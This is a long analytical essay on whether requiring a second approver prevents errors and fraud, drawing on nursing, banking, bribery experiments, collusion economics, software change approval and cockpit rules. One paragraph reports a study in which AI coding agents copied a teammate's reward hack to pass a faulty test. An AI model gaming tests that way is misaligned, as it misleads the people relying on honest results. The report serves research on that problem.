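Experiments have found both the problem and the solution suggested by the table. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people monitored an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Partners who expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and these pairs outperformed individuals.

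Cymek's own experiments are more encouraging for co-signing. Participants searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. In the first experiment, neither member of a pair saw the other's results. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone and slightly more than the 65% Cymek calculated for two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6 for people working alone. In co-signing, a false alarm would mean refusing a sound payment.

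In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but were produced by a script. The script marked every target correctly for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed all nine targets in the final quarter. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors did, 7.0 seconds against 8.9, but they still found about a third of those nine, nearly the same as people working alone. This is evidence against the idea that seeing good work makes people stop looking.

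That counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the participants were strangers with one task and an hour to do it. Cymek notes that in an earlier study, where people had several tasks at once, second checkers put in considerably less effort when they could see a reliable partner's results. Those conditions are closer to the situation of an approver with a full inbox and a trusted colleague.

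### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have the longest record of using the rule on ordinary decisions. Many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it, especially if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. Most of the errors are honest mistakes, so this evidence is more useful for judging whether the second check is real than for judging how well it resists a manipulator.

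In an early comparison published in 1992, Kruse and colleagues randomly assigned three wards of an Australian geriatric unit to different schedules. One ward switched from double to single checks, one switched from single to double, and the third always used two nurses. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, the wards recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The error rate was 29% lower with two nurses, but that meant only about one fewer error per 1,160 doses. According to Schwappach and colleagues, the researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically.

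The bigger problem is that the researchers counted errors using patients' charts and staff reports of their own incidents. Studies in which an observer watches the nurses typically find errors in 20% to 25% of doses, so the wards' records probably missed nearly all of them. The recorded error rate also fell in all three wards during the study, perhaps because the staff knew they were being studied.

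*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research up to October 2018. The reviewers found 13 studies with relevant numbers and rated only three as good. One of the three measured only how often nurses did the checks. In another, from Finland, researchers watched nurses give 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses had checked. The third was a simulation. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded there was too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors.

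Some of the weaker studies had serious flaws. A trial of 5,238 insulin injections took its error counts for double-checked doses from nurses' anonymous reports, and its counts for single-checked doses from medical records. People tend to underreport their own errors, so this difference would make double-checking look better even if it had no effect. The apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurses giving many injections.

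The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit organisation, objected to the review's conclusion. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* argued that all seven studies that compared error rates had favoured double checks. That count is generous, because one of the seven recorded four errors in seven months with double checks and five in seven months without, and in another, nine of the ten errors under double checks reached the patient, compared with 16 of the 23 under single checks. ISMP is more convincing when it says that weak studies don't show the practice to be useless, and that few of them tested what it recommends, which is a small number of independent checks on the most dangerous drugs.

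The next large study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), measured independence directly. Trained observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Its policy explained, with a flow chart, that the second nurse must check the dose without the first nurse telling her what to expect. Nurses did this for 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5% they did what the researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse tells the other some of what she is supposed to verify. A nurse might hold up a syringe and say "five milligrams of morphine", and her colleague would look at the syringe and agree. The remaining 6.5%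 received an incomplete check or none.

Doses that two nurses had checked contained 72 errors per 100, and doses without a full double check contained 71 per 100. (Many errors were minor departures from procedure, and one dose could contain several.) After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors. The estimate is fairly uncertain because only 231 of these doses went without a full double check, and the results are compatible with double checks cutting the odds of an error by a third or raising them by a fifth. But the practice is expensive for a benefit so hard to detect. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, and the researchers estimated that this added up to 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, or about A$2.7 million a year.

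Double checks were associated with fewer errors when the hospital left them optional. Nurses chose to have a colleague check 416 of 1,577 such doses, and those had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because something worries her gets a more attentive check than one who needs a signature. But nurses were also less likely to ask when they were doing several things at once, so the doses they had checked may already have been safer. The researchers adjusted for this and other known differences, but not for any they hadn't measured.

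Nurses rarely do the check properly, and a review of 14 studies by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, found mostly practical reasons: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Reminders, training with feedback, and audits using barcode records improved adherence, but only four of the studies tested any remedy. Zhao and colleagues also warn that many studies count a check as done when someone has recorded it, which is a poor guide to whether anyone looked. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check.

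### When the second check is real

If nurses rarely check independently, the failure of double-checking on real wards is weak evidence about what independent checks could achieve. Simulations are a better test, because researchers can plant errors and see whether nurses find them.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a drug to a simulated patient under a single or a double check. Every nurse in the double-check group caught a vial of the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group. For a wrong dose, which took a calculation to spot, the figures were 33% and 9%. Independent checks caught both kinds of error more often than primed ones.

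The trial was small, however, and the result for the wrong dose could be due to chance. It also used insulin for the double checks and midazolam, a sedative, for the single checks, so nurses may have been more careful with insulin because they are used to double-checking it. Two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still gave the wrong dose.

A larger trial avoids the problem of different drugs. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through sets of drugs containing planted errors, and each did both single and independent double checks in random order. Single checks caught 66.3% of errors and double checks caught 77.7%. If both nurses had checked as well as they did alone, and their misses had been unrelated, double checks would have caught about 89%. The second nurse therefore provided about half of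 the improvement expected under those assumptions, and double checking took five extra minutes per set of drugs.

The effect differed sharply with experience. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63.2% with one checker to 82.5% with two, close to the 86% that full independence would give. Among less experienced nurses it went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. These nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker of two. This fits the effort model, which predicts that people relax when they know someone else will look. The model doesn't explain why experienced nurses relaxed so much less. They may have had more room to improve, since they had caught fewer errors alone.

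The second person's task can matter more than their presence. A table in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* includes a simulation by White and colleagues (2010), in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs meant for a different patient. She caught 80% of these errors when the checklist specifically told her to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it did not. ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* also reports a benefit among doctors, in a randomised trial where systematic cross-checks reduced adverse events.

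Based on the same findings, ISMP advises hospitals to use double checks sparingly, so that staff have time to do them properly, and to first consider measures that depend less on vigilance, such as barcode scanners. The second nurse should work without knowing the first one's result and check whether the drug makes sense for the patient, as well as whether it matches the order. In the clerk's company, the head of accounts would work out from the contract what the firm owes and to whom before looking at the clerk's entry.

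### Three approvers at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent nearly $900 million to lenders after three people had approved the payment. The bank handled payments on a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent the lenders the entire outstanding principal, using its own money. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal trial court in New York explained how this happened in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

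Some of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon owed them interest up to that day. The easiest way to pay this interest in Citibank's software was to record the whole loan as repaid and divert the principal into an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. To do this, the user had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal".

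Citibank called its procedure a six-eye review. The first person, who worked for a contractor in India, entered the payment. He filled in only the "principal" field, believing this was enough to keep the principal inside the bank. The second, a colleague at the same contractor, reviewed the entries and approved them because he believed the same thing. He then emailed a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware for final approval, noting that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The manager also believed that the one field was enough, and replied that everything looked good.

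The software then displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but didn't give the amount. All three expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning fitted what they already believed.

Nobody had deceived them, and nothing in the court's account suggests that any of them was lazy. They all misunderstood the software in the same way, and each of them reviewed the same screen with that misunderstanding in mind. The manager's check was also primed in the nurses' sense, since the email had told him what he would find. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.

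Checking more carefully might not have helped, because someone who thinks that one field is enough can study it for an hour and still approve the payment. The approvers needed to ask a different question, such as whether the amount leaving the bank matched the interest due, since the two differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

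## The economists' case: a co-signer is one more person to corrupt

The three people who approved Citibank's payment were honest. Economists who study collusion worry about approvers who are dishonest, or who become dishonest once someone offers them enough. A supplier who can't deceive the head of accounts may be able to bribe her, and a clerk who wants to steal may be able to offer her a share.

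### Tirole's supervisor

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) sets out the basic model, which has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In Tirole's example, the worker makes parts and the owner has to pay for them before finding out which are faulty. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many faulty parts she found.

If nobody can make secret payments, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives her no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when she reports more faults. He then knows as much as if he had inspected the sample himself.

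If each fault she reports costs the worker €10, the worker will pay her up to €10 to leave it out, and her fixed wage gives her no reason to refuse. Tirole concludes that in this example the owner learns nothing from the supervisor and would do better not to hire one. She is still of some use if the owner eventually learns something about the quality of the parts and can base her pay on it.

Tirole expected most of these secret payments to be favours rather than cash. He cited the French sociologist Crozier, who studied an accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, as evidence that such alliances exist. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers, and that managers had great trouble learning from the foremen what went on in the workshops.

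### Setting two approvers against each other

A second supervisor can help even if she is as corruptible as the first. Suppose a clerk alone approves a company's invoices, and a supplier bills the company for work the supplier never did. The supplier will make €80,000 if the company pays, so it will offer the clerk up to €80,000 to stay silent. To get the clerk to report the fraud, the company has to offer a reward of more than €80,000, which would use up everything it saved by not paying the invoice.

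Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) showed in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* that two supervisors who hold evidence of the fraud can police each other for about half that reward. The supplier must now silence both approvers, so it can offer them no more than €40,000 each. The company promises €41,000 to an approver who exposes a colleague for hiding the fraud. It also punishes the exposed colleague, for instance by dismissal, which we suppose is as bad as losing €41,000. The table shows what each approver gains or loses, in thousands of euros, if the supplier offers each of them €40,000 and they have to report at the same time.

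| | Head of accounts reports | Head of accounts keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk reports | Both get 0 | Clerk gets 41, head of accounts loses 1 |
| Clerk keeps quiet | Clerk loses 1, head of accounts gets 41 | Both get 40 |

The clerk is €1,000 better off reporting whatever the head of accounts does, and the head of accounts faces the same choice. Both therefore report, although both would be richer if they kept quiet. The supplier can't prevent this by offering one of them a larger share, because the other would then get less than €40,000 and would report. The company doesn't have to pay the reward, because when both report, neither has a guilty colleague to expose.

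So far the economics supports co-signing, and neither approver has to be honest. Each only has to prefer €41,000 to €40,000.

### Friendship, repetition and order

A margin of €1,000 is easy to overcome, because two approvers who would each give up more than that to avoid betraying a friend can trust each other to keep quiet. The company could raise the reward, but Kofman and Lawarrée cap it at what the fraud is worth, here €80,000. With a larger reward, the supplier and an approver could profit by staging a fraud and splitting the reward.

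Repeated dealings do more damage. Kofman and Lawarrée mention them only in a footnote, but their effect is easy to work out. Let *d* be the chance, after each false invoice, that the same two approvers will receive another like it. Suppose an approver who reports once will never get another bribe. If both always keep quiet, each can expect bribes totalling 40 + 40*d* + 40*d*² + …, which equals 40/(1 − *d*) thousand euros. A reward of €41,000 is therefore too small once *d* exceeds 1/41, or about 2.4%, and even €80,000 is too small once *d* exceeds one half.

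The two approvers must also be unable to talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée think a government or a large corporation can arrange this, because it has many supervisors to choose from.

The order of signing matters too. In most co-signing systems the clerk signs first and everybody knows it. The clerk then has no guilty colleague to expose and can't earn the reward, so a token bribe is enough, provided the clerk expects the head of accounts to accept hers. The supplier can offer the head of accounts €42,000, which is more than the reward, and keep most of the other €38,000. Kofman and Lawarrée found that the company can't prevent collusion when both approvers know their positions. They propose hiding the order from the first approver, revealing it to the second only some of the time, and never letting the supplier know whether the second has been told. A second approver who knows that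 a colleague has already taken a bribe will demand a larger bribe than the supplier finds worth paying.

A company could instead reward the clerk for reporting the supplier's offer. But in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée point out that such rewards also go to honest people who would have refused the bribe anyway. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), they describe a drawback of harsher penalties for the briber, who will pay more for silence the more he stands to lose. If exposure also cost the supplier a €100,000 fine, the supplier would pay up to €180,000 in bribes, and the company would have to offer each approver a reward of more than €90,000.

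### Schikora's bribery experiment

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested a co-signing rule against bribery with 192 participants in Munich. Those playing the briber could send an official up to 12 units, worth five cents each, and the experimenter tripled whatever they sent. The official could reject the transfer, or keep it and then decide whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from the "public", which meant either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The instructions never mentioned bribes or corruption. Everyone played ten rounds with the same partners.

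In half of the sessions, two officials had to agree. They first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that failed too, the deal did not go through, so either official could veto it.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. If two officials had each agreed to a quarter of the deals independently, about 6% would have succeeded. Instead, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. Deciding together therefore increased corruption by much more than splitting the bribe reduced it.

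The officials' first choices help to explain why the veto failed. Where each received the full bribe, both favoured the corrupt deal from the start in 24% of cases. If everyone had stuck to their first choice, corrupt deals would have succeeded about as often as with a lone official. But the officials disagreed in another 32% of cases, and in 73% of these the one who wanted the deal won over the other. Where the officials split the bribe, 53% of disagreements ended in a corrupt deal.

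Officials in pairs were also more willing than lone officials to take part before they had discussed a deal. About 40% of their first choices favoured it (the 24% plus half of the 32%), compared with a 25% success rate for officials deciding alone. Some of this difference may come from earlier rounds, since partners who had already agreed to cooperate with the briber didn't need to argue about it again.

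Schikora divided the messages into 132 statements. Of these, 56% were about how to get the most money out of the briber, usually by doing the favour so that he would pay again. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, and most of those also mentioned profit. When someone did raise the harm, an argument for profit followed more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

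Pairs also bargained harder than individuals. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of two units had a 15% chance of leading to a corrupt deal with a lone official and a 9% chance with a pair who each received the full amount. For a bribe of nine units, the chances were 64% and 89%. Bribers learned to pay more because pairs were more likely to refuse small bribes and reward large ones.

A deal also failed if an official kept the bribe and did nothing in return, so some of the failed deals didn't reflect honesty. Doing so saved the official 4 units but put later bribes at risk. Part of Schikora's result is therefore that two people are better than one at seeing where their long-term profit lies. The result also comes from only 28 pairs of officials. The experiment had every feature that weakens the veto in theory: the partners never changed, they could talk, and neither could earn anything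 by exposing the other.

### What talking does

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch got a more favourable result in 2018. They applied the rule to the other side of the deal, so that two potential bribers had to agree before they could pay. The rule had no effect when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

In a student seminar paper at the University of Passau, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noticed that Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not communicate, whereas Schikora's officials could. The groups of three in Frank and colleagues' experiment in Germany and China could communicate too, and the rule also failed to reduce corruption there. Horten therefore had 177 people play a bribery game in which two officials either decided separately or could first chat for 30 seconds. She gave the players new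 partners in every round.

Without the chat, each official accepted 50% of bribes, and both accepted in 25% of cases, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, each accepted 52%, and both accepted in 41% of cases. Talking barely changed how willing people were to take a bribe, but it made their decisions more likely to match. In the formula for two approvers, ρ rose from 0 to about 0.56.

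The chat also raised joint refusals from 25% to 38%. But under a co-signing rule one refusal is enough to stop a deal, so a second adds nothing. If approvers agree more often without becoming more honest, only the briber gains, because more deals get both signatures.

Horten's experiment is weak evidence of how often people would take real bribes, because the players received snacks instead of money and the harm to society consisted of the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper. Her significance test also appears to treat every bribe as a separate observation, although each person made several decisions. The experiment is better evidence of how quickly two people can stop being independent, since half a minute between near-strangers was enough.

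### Lying together

Two people can also cheat without discussing it. *Collaboration study shows people lie more when colluding* (Yirka, 2015) describes an experiment by Weisel and Shalvi in which one player privately rolled a die and reported the number to a second, who then rolled and reported too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Honest pairs would match one time in six. The pairs in the experiment reported matches about five times as often as that, and 48% more often than people who rolled and reported both numbers alone. Pairs cheated less brazenly when the two players' payoffs were not aligned.

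The second player resembles a second approver because their report decides whether anyone gets paid. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that people in this position feel torn between being honest and being a good partner, and often choose to be a good partner.

Later research, including a 2021 meta-analysis by Leib and colleagues, also found that people cheat more when they can do it together. But Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* that the partners in these studies had no reason to cheat each other, whereas real thieves do. A clerk who wants to steal needs a partner dishonest enough to help, and such a partner may also be dishonest enough to take the clerk's share.

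To study this, Andrighetto and colleagues gave 378 students in Rome a version of the die game that rewarded betrayal. As before, two players who reported the same number each earned that amount. But if the second player reported exactly one less than the first, he earned the sum of both numbers and the first got nothing. If the first player reported six, the second could report six and earn 6, or report five and earn 11. Anyone could choose not to play and receive a guaranteed 2, which was more than an honest pair could expect to earn. The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of six, choosing partners within the group.

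When players saw only their current partner's last report, 9% to 12% of pairings ended in two sixes, and 37% to 39% ended in betrayal. When everyone could see the whole group's reports from the previous round, 39% ended in two sixes and 31% in betrayal. By chance, the groups with this public record had more experienced and more dishonest players, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Players who had cheated more when rolling alone were also more likely to betray a partner.

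For a company, this suggests that collusion is harder between strangers than between colleagues who know each other's history. That fits a 2016 finding by the accounting firm KPMG, reported by Andrighetto and colleagues, that 62% of 750 fraudsters had colluded, and that colluders tended to be more senior and to have worked longer at the company than those who acted alone. But these figures cover only people who got caught. They also don't show that co-signing fails, because a rule that stopped every lone thief would leave only frauds by people working together.

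Cheating can spread among AI agents without any bribe. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems containing a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking their instructions. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that the record nearly always marked as rejected. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

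### How far the games carry over

Schikora's participants earned about €14 on average and those in Rome about €17, and nobody risked a job or a prison sentence. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a meta-analysis finding that small differences in stakes hardly affect cheating on die rolls, but that is weak evidence about the effect of raising the stakes from €6 to €80,000.

The lack of a risk of punishment is probably a bigger gap in this evidence than the size of the stakes. Schikora replaced that risk with the fixed cost of 4 units. Abbink and colleagues, whose earlier bribery game was the basis for the one by Horten and others, found that even a 0.3% chance of being discovered and expelled without pay significantly reduced corruption.

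The bribe also reached both of Schikora's officials automatically, so neither had to find an accomplice. An official who suggested taking it risked nothing, because the other could veto the deal but not report it. In a real office, a supplier or a clerk has to approach the second approver, who may go to the police.

This makes a second approver more useful than the games suggest. Suppose one approver in ten would take the supplier's bribe and the rest would report it. If we ignore the cost of the bribes, deterring a supplier who stands to gain €80,000 takes a penalty of about €8,900 when there is one approver. With two independent approvers, the attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, and a penalty of about €800 deters it. If the approvers' honesty is correlated at ρ = 0.5, perhaps because the same manager hired them both, the penalty needs to be about €4,700.

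So I would not expect a real company to double its bribery by adding a second approver, as Schikora's sessions nearly did.

Long-time colleagues who can talk to each other do not use their vetoes independently, and this is the finding more likely to carry over.

### Rotation and anonymity

Rotating approvers limits how long they deal with the same people. Tirole argued that lasting relationships help people enforce secret deals, and thought this might explain why firms hire consultants and governments move civil servants around. But outsiders who are paid by the people they check have their own reasons to be lenient.

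In the example of the false invoices, rotation works by lowering *d*, the chance that the same two approvers will meet again over a similar fraud. Rotation has to be frequent to have much effect. If the supplier sends an invoice every month and the company changes its approvers every three years, *d* is about 97% for most of that time, and no reward below €80,000 can break the alliance. If the company instead draws the second approver at random from ten people for each invoice, *d* falls to 10% and a reward of about €44,500 is enough. This assumes that the ten don't learn of one another's deals. If they do, they have something like the public record that helped the students in Rome cheat together.

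Random selection also makes it harder to arrange a fraud in advance. If one of the ten is corrupt, a clerk who can choose the second approver will choose that person, but under random selection the false invoice has a 90% chance of going to someone honest. A pool in which any checker may pick up any payment, like the one Citi offers, lacks this protection if the accomplice can get to the payment first.

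Keeping the approvers' names secret from each other would go further, since they couldn't strike a deal without being able to find each other. But it would also stop the head of accounts from ringing the clerk to ask why a payment is so urgent, and such a call might reveal an honest mistake or a forged email. A company could let the two question each other through a recorded channel that hides their names, so that anyone who proposed a bribe would leave evidence.

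## The case from cost: delay, wrongful refusals and hold-up

Rotating approvers, drawing them at random and recording what they say to each other make corruption harder, but they also make honest payments slower and more expensive. Critics of co-signing's cost can accept that the second approver is careful, independent and incorruptible, and still point out that nearly every request she sees is sound. Her time, the delays and the good payments she blocks cost the company money even if no fraudster ever writes to it.

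### A break-even test

Suppose one payment request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the clerk alone falls for 10% of the frauds. If the head of accounts must also approve each request, and her errors are correlated with the clerk's at ρ = 0.5, the share of frauds that succeed falls to 5.5%. On requests for €500,000, her check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.045 × €500,000, or €22.50 per request. On requests for €5,000, it saves about €0.23.

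Suppose each check takes €10 of her time and each wrongful refusal costs the company €100 in phone calls and late fees. If her refusals are independent of the clerk's, she wrongly refuses another 4.75% of requests, which adds an average of €4.75 per request and brings the total cost to €14.75. On average, the company gains €7.75 each time she checks a €500,000 request and loses about €14.50 each time she checks a €5,000 one. If it makes 10,000 payments of €5,000 a year, it will spend about €147,500 to prevent €2,250 of fraud.

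In general, let *f* be the share of requests that are fraudulent, *g* the fall in the chance that a fraud succeeds, and *L* the loss from a successful fraud after any recovery. Let *c* be the cost of the approver's time, *r* the rise in the share of sound requests refused, and *D* the cost of one refusal. When frauds are rare, the second approver is worth having if

*f* × *g* × *L* > *c* + *r* × *D*

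With the figures above, she breaks even when *L* is about €328,000. The table shows how that changes if we alter one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Payment size at which a second approver breaks even |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | €328,000 |
| The bank recovers half of any stolen money | €656,000 |
| The two approvers' errors about frauds are independent | €164,000 |
| Refusing a sound request costs nothing | €222,000 |
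| One request in 50 is fraudulent | €16,000 |

The size of a payment and the chance of getting it back affect *L*, so the threshold for a second signature should depend on both. A large payment that the bank can easily recall may need less checking than a smaller one that it can't. But the share of requests that are fraudulent makes the biggest difference in the table. If one in 50 requests that name a new account and demand secrecy is fraudulent, the company should check those of about €16,000 or more, and can leave much larger routine payments to the clerk.

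A higher threshold doesn't always solve the problem, because refusing a large payment may cost more than refusing a small one. The earlier break-even figure of €470 per refusal, which left out the approver's time, is about 0.095% of a €500,000 payment. If refusals cost more than that share of the payment, a second approver loses the company money at every payment size. Irreversibility matters for refusals too. Refusing a payment costs little if the clerk can resubmit it tomorrow, but a refusal that loses the company an acquisition can be as irreversible as a transfer to a fraudster.

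The test also depends on the fraud rate, which few companies know. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a company still has a 37% chance of seeing no frauds in 1,000 requests. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 90%. A company therefore learns little about which rate applies from a year without fraud, though the break-even payment is ten times larger at the lower rate.

### Slow approval in Punjab

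Some of the burden of approval falls on people outside the organisation, who then charge it higher prices. The economists Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat studied this in a field experiment with procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who buy everyday goods such as paper and pens for public offices. An officer chooses the supplier and agrees the price, but the Accountant General's office has to approve the payment. This is meant to stop officers from wasting money or taking kickbacks.

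The experiment covered 600 officers in 26 districts. The economists randomly gave some officers more authority, some bonuses for good purchasing, some both, and some neither. Officers with more authority got cash to spend on small purchases without prior approval. The government also gave the Accountant General's office, which approved their other purchases, a fixed list of the documents it could demand.

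Giving officers this authority, without a bonus, lowered prices by 9% and did not reduce quality. An officer who takes a kickback typically lets the supplier overcharge, so prices should have risen if approval had been preventing much corruption.

Delay seems to explain much of the result. Some approvers tended to hold payments back until the end of the fiscal year, and giving officers more authority lowered prices more when they dealt with these approvers. A supplier who may have to wait months for payment has reason to charge more. Bonuses had little effect overall and lowered prices only where approvers were prompt, presumably because an officer who bargains hard still can't do much about a payment that someone else is delaying.

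VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes that in many places approval before payment is "probably doing more harm than good". It suggests giving officials more autonomy and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards.

Because the economists assigned authority at random, the experiment is strong evidence that requiring approval can itself raise costs. But the goods were cheap and standard, and a second approver is of little use for such purchases under the break-even test too. Most of the purchases also still needed some kind of approval. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if officials could make large, irreversible transfers alone, and it did not involve outsiders trying to deceive them. Much of the harm came from slow approvers, so a government might keep the approval and set a deadline for it.

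### Hold-up

An approver can also delay on purpose to get a bribe or a favour, as when a department head refuses to sign a colleague's contract until he supports her budget. This hold-up harms the person making an honest request, whereas the collusion that worried Tirole harms the employer, because the approver is rewarded for consenting to bad requests.

Requiring more signatures makes hold-up worse. Suppose a permit is worth between €0 and €100 to each applicant, with all values equally common, and an official who must sign it can demand a fee. A single official earns the most by charging €50, which half of the applicants will pay. If two officials must both sign and each sets her own fee, each charges about €33. The total is then €67, and only a third of applicants go ahead. Together the two officials collect an average of €22 per applicant, less than the €25 a single official would collect,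 because each ignores the revenue the other loses when her fee drives applicants away.

If either of two officials may sign alone, applicants can go to the cheaper one, and competition drives the fee towards zero. Requiring everyone to approve protects best against fraud but is also most exposed to hold-up, since any one person can block approval. A two-of-three rule is a useful compromise, because the other two can sign if one person demands a favour.

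A right of appeal works in a similar way. Suppose anyone refused by the second approver may appeal to a third person, whose approval is then enough. If the approvers are independent, and each falls for 10% of frauds and wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests, a fraudster who always appeals succeeds 1.9% of the time, up from 1% without appeals. But wrongful refusals fall from 9.75% to 5.2%, close to the clerk's 5% when deciding alone. The appeal thus keeps most of the protection and removes nearly all of the additional refusals, as long as the third person judges the request afresh.

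The slow payments in Punjab could have been hold-up, but idleness or caution could also have caused them. We can't tell which from the fall in prices.

### Outside approval of software changes

Software companies must decide thousands of times a year whether a change needs approval. A faulty change can take a website or payment system offline, so many companies require approval from a senior manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), from a research programme on how organisations build and release software, examined whether this helps, using a survey of almost 1,000 people in the industry.

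DORA sorted the respondents' teams into four groups, from "elite" to "low", by how often they released software, how long changes took to reach users, how often changes failed, and how quickly they fixed failures. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the "low" group. DORA also found no evidence that outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

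The first finding partly repeats the complaint about delay. Two of the four measures are about speed, so a slow approval process can get a team rated a low performer even if its software is excellent. The finding about failures is more damaging to the case for approval, because preventing failures is what approval is for.

DORA's explanation is that when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large, risky batches. Suppose each change has an independent 5% chance of causing a failure. If a team releases ten changes one at a time, 5% of its releases fail on average. If it releases all ten together, the release has about a 40% chance of failing, and the team then has ten possible causes to investigate. But the ten changes contain the same number of faults on average either way, so a higher failure rate per release can exaggerate how much worse the software has become.

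The survey can't establish that outside approval causes poor performance. Companies that suffer many failures may add approvals in response, as DORA notes organisations often do. Large companies also tend to have heavier procedures and more tangled software. DORA found that companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse and attributed this to both features, whose effects a survey of this kind cannot easily separate.

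*The New Change Management*, a study by the market research firm Forrester, reports that effective change management correlates strongly with keeping services available. However, sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability, business results or failure rates. Forrester criticises companies for applying heavy procedures to low-risk changes.

Both organisations want some limits on what developers can release. DORA recommends that another member of the same team approve every change, which is still a co-signing rule. The reviewer is close enough to the work to understand it and sees the change while it is still small. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also advises companies to flag high-risk changes for additional scrutiny. It argues that when every change goes through the same process, reviewers have less attention for the ones that need it. This is another reason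 to set thresholds by risk. Checking trivial requests costs money and may also make people worse at checking the important ones.

### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight deliberately crashed it in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had locked the cockpit door after the captain left. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, but this also let one person inside keep everyone else out, including the captain.

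Three days later, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded by recommending, in *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When a pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually step in. The attendant can open the door and call for help but does not approve the pilot's actions, so this isn't strictly a co-signing rule. The argument over whether the attendant's presence was worth the trouble is one of the best-documented disputes about the burden of requiring a second person.

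The recommendation was temporary and not binding, and EASA surveyed the industry about it the next year. EASA (2016) reported nearly 3,800 answers, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, EASA also analysed a smaller set of 268 answers, which included all those from airlines, national authorities and trade associations but only a sample from individuals. Of these, 165 did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. Among respondents who saw new risks, security was the most common concern, while others mentioned distraction, or stress and extra work for the cabin crew.

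EASA warned that the survey might not represent the industry. Many of the answers also came from pilots who would be watched under the rule, or from their unions. They had an interest in the outcome, though their objections could still be valid.

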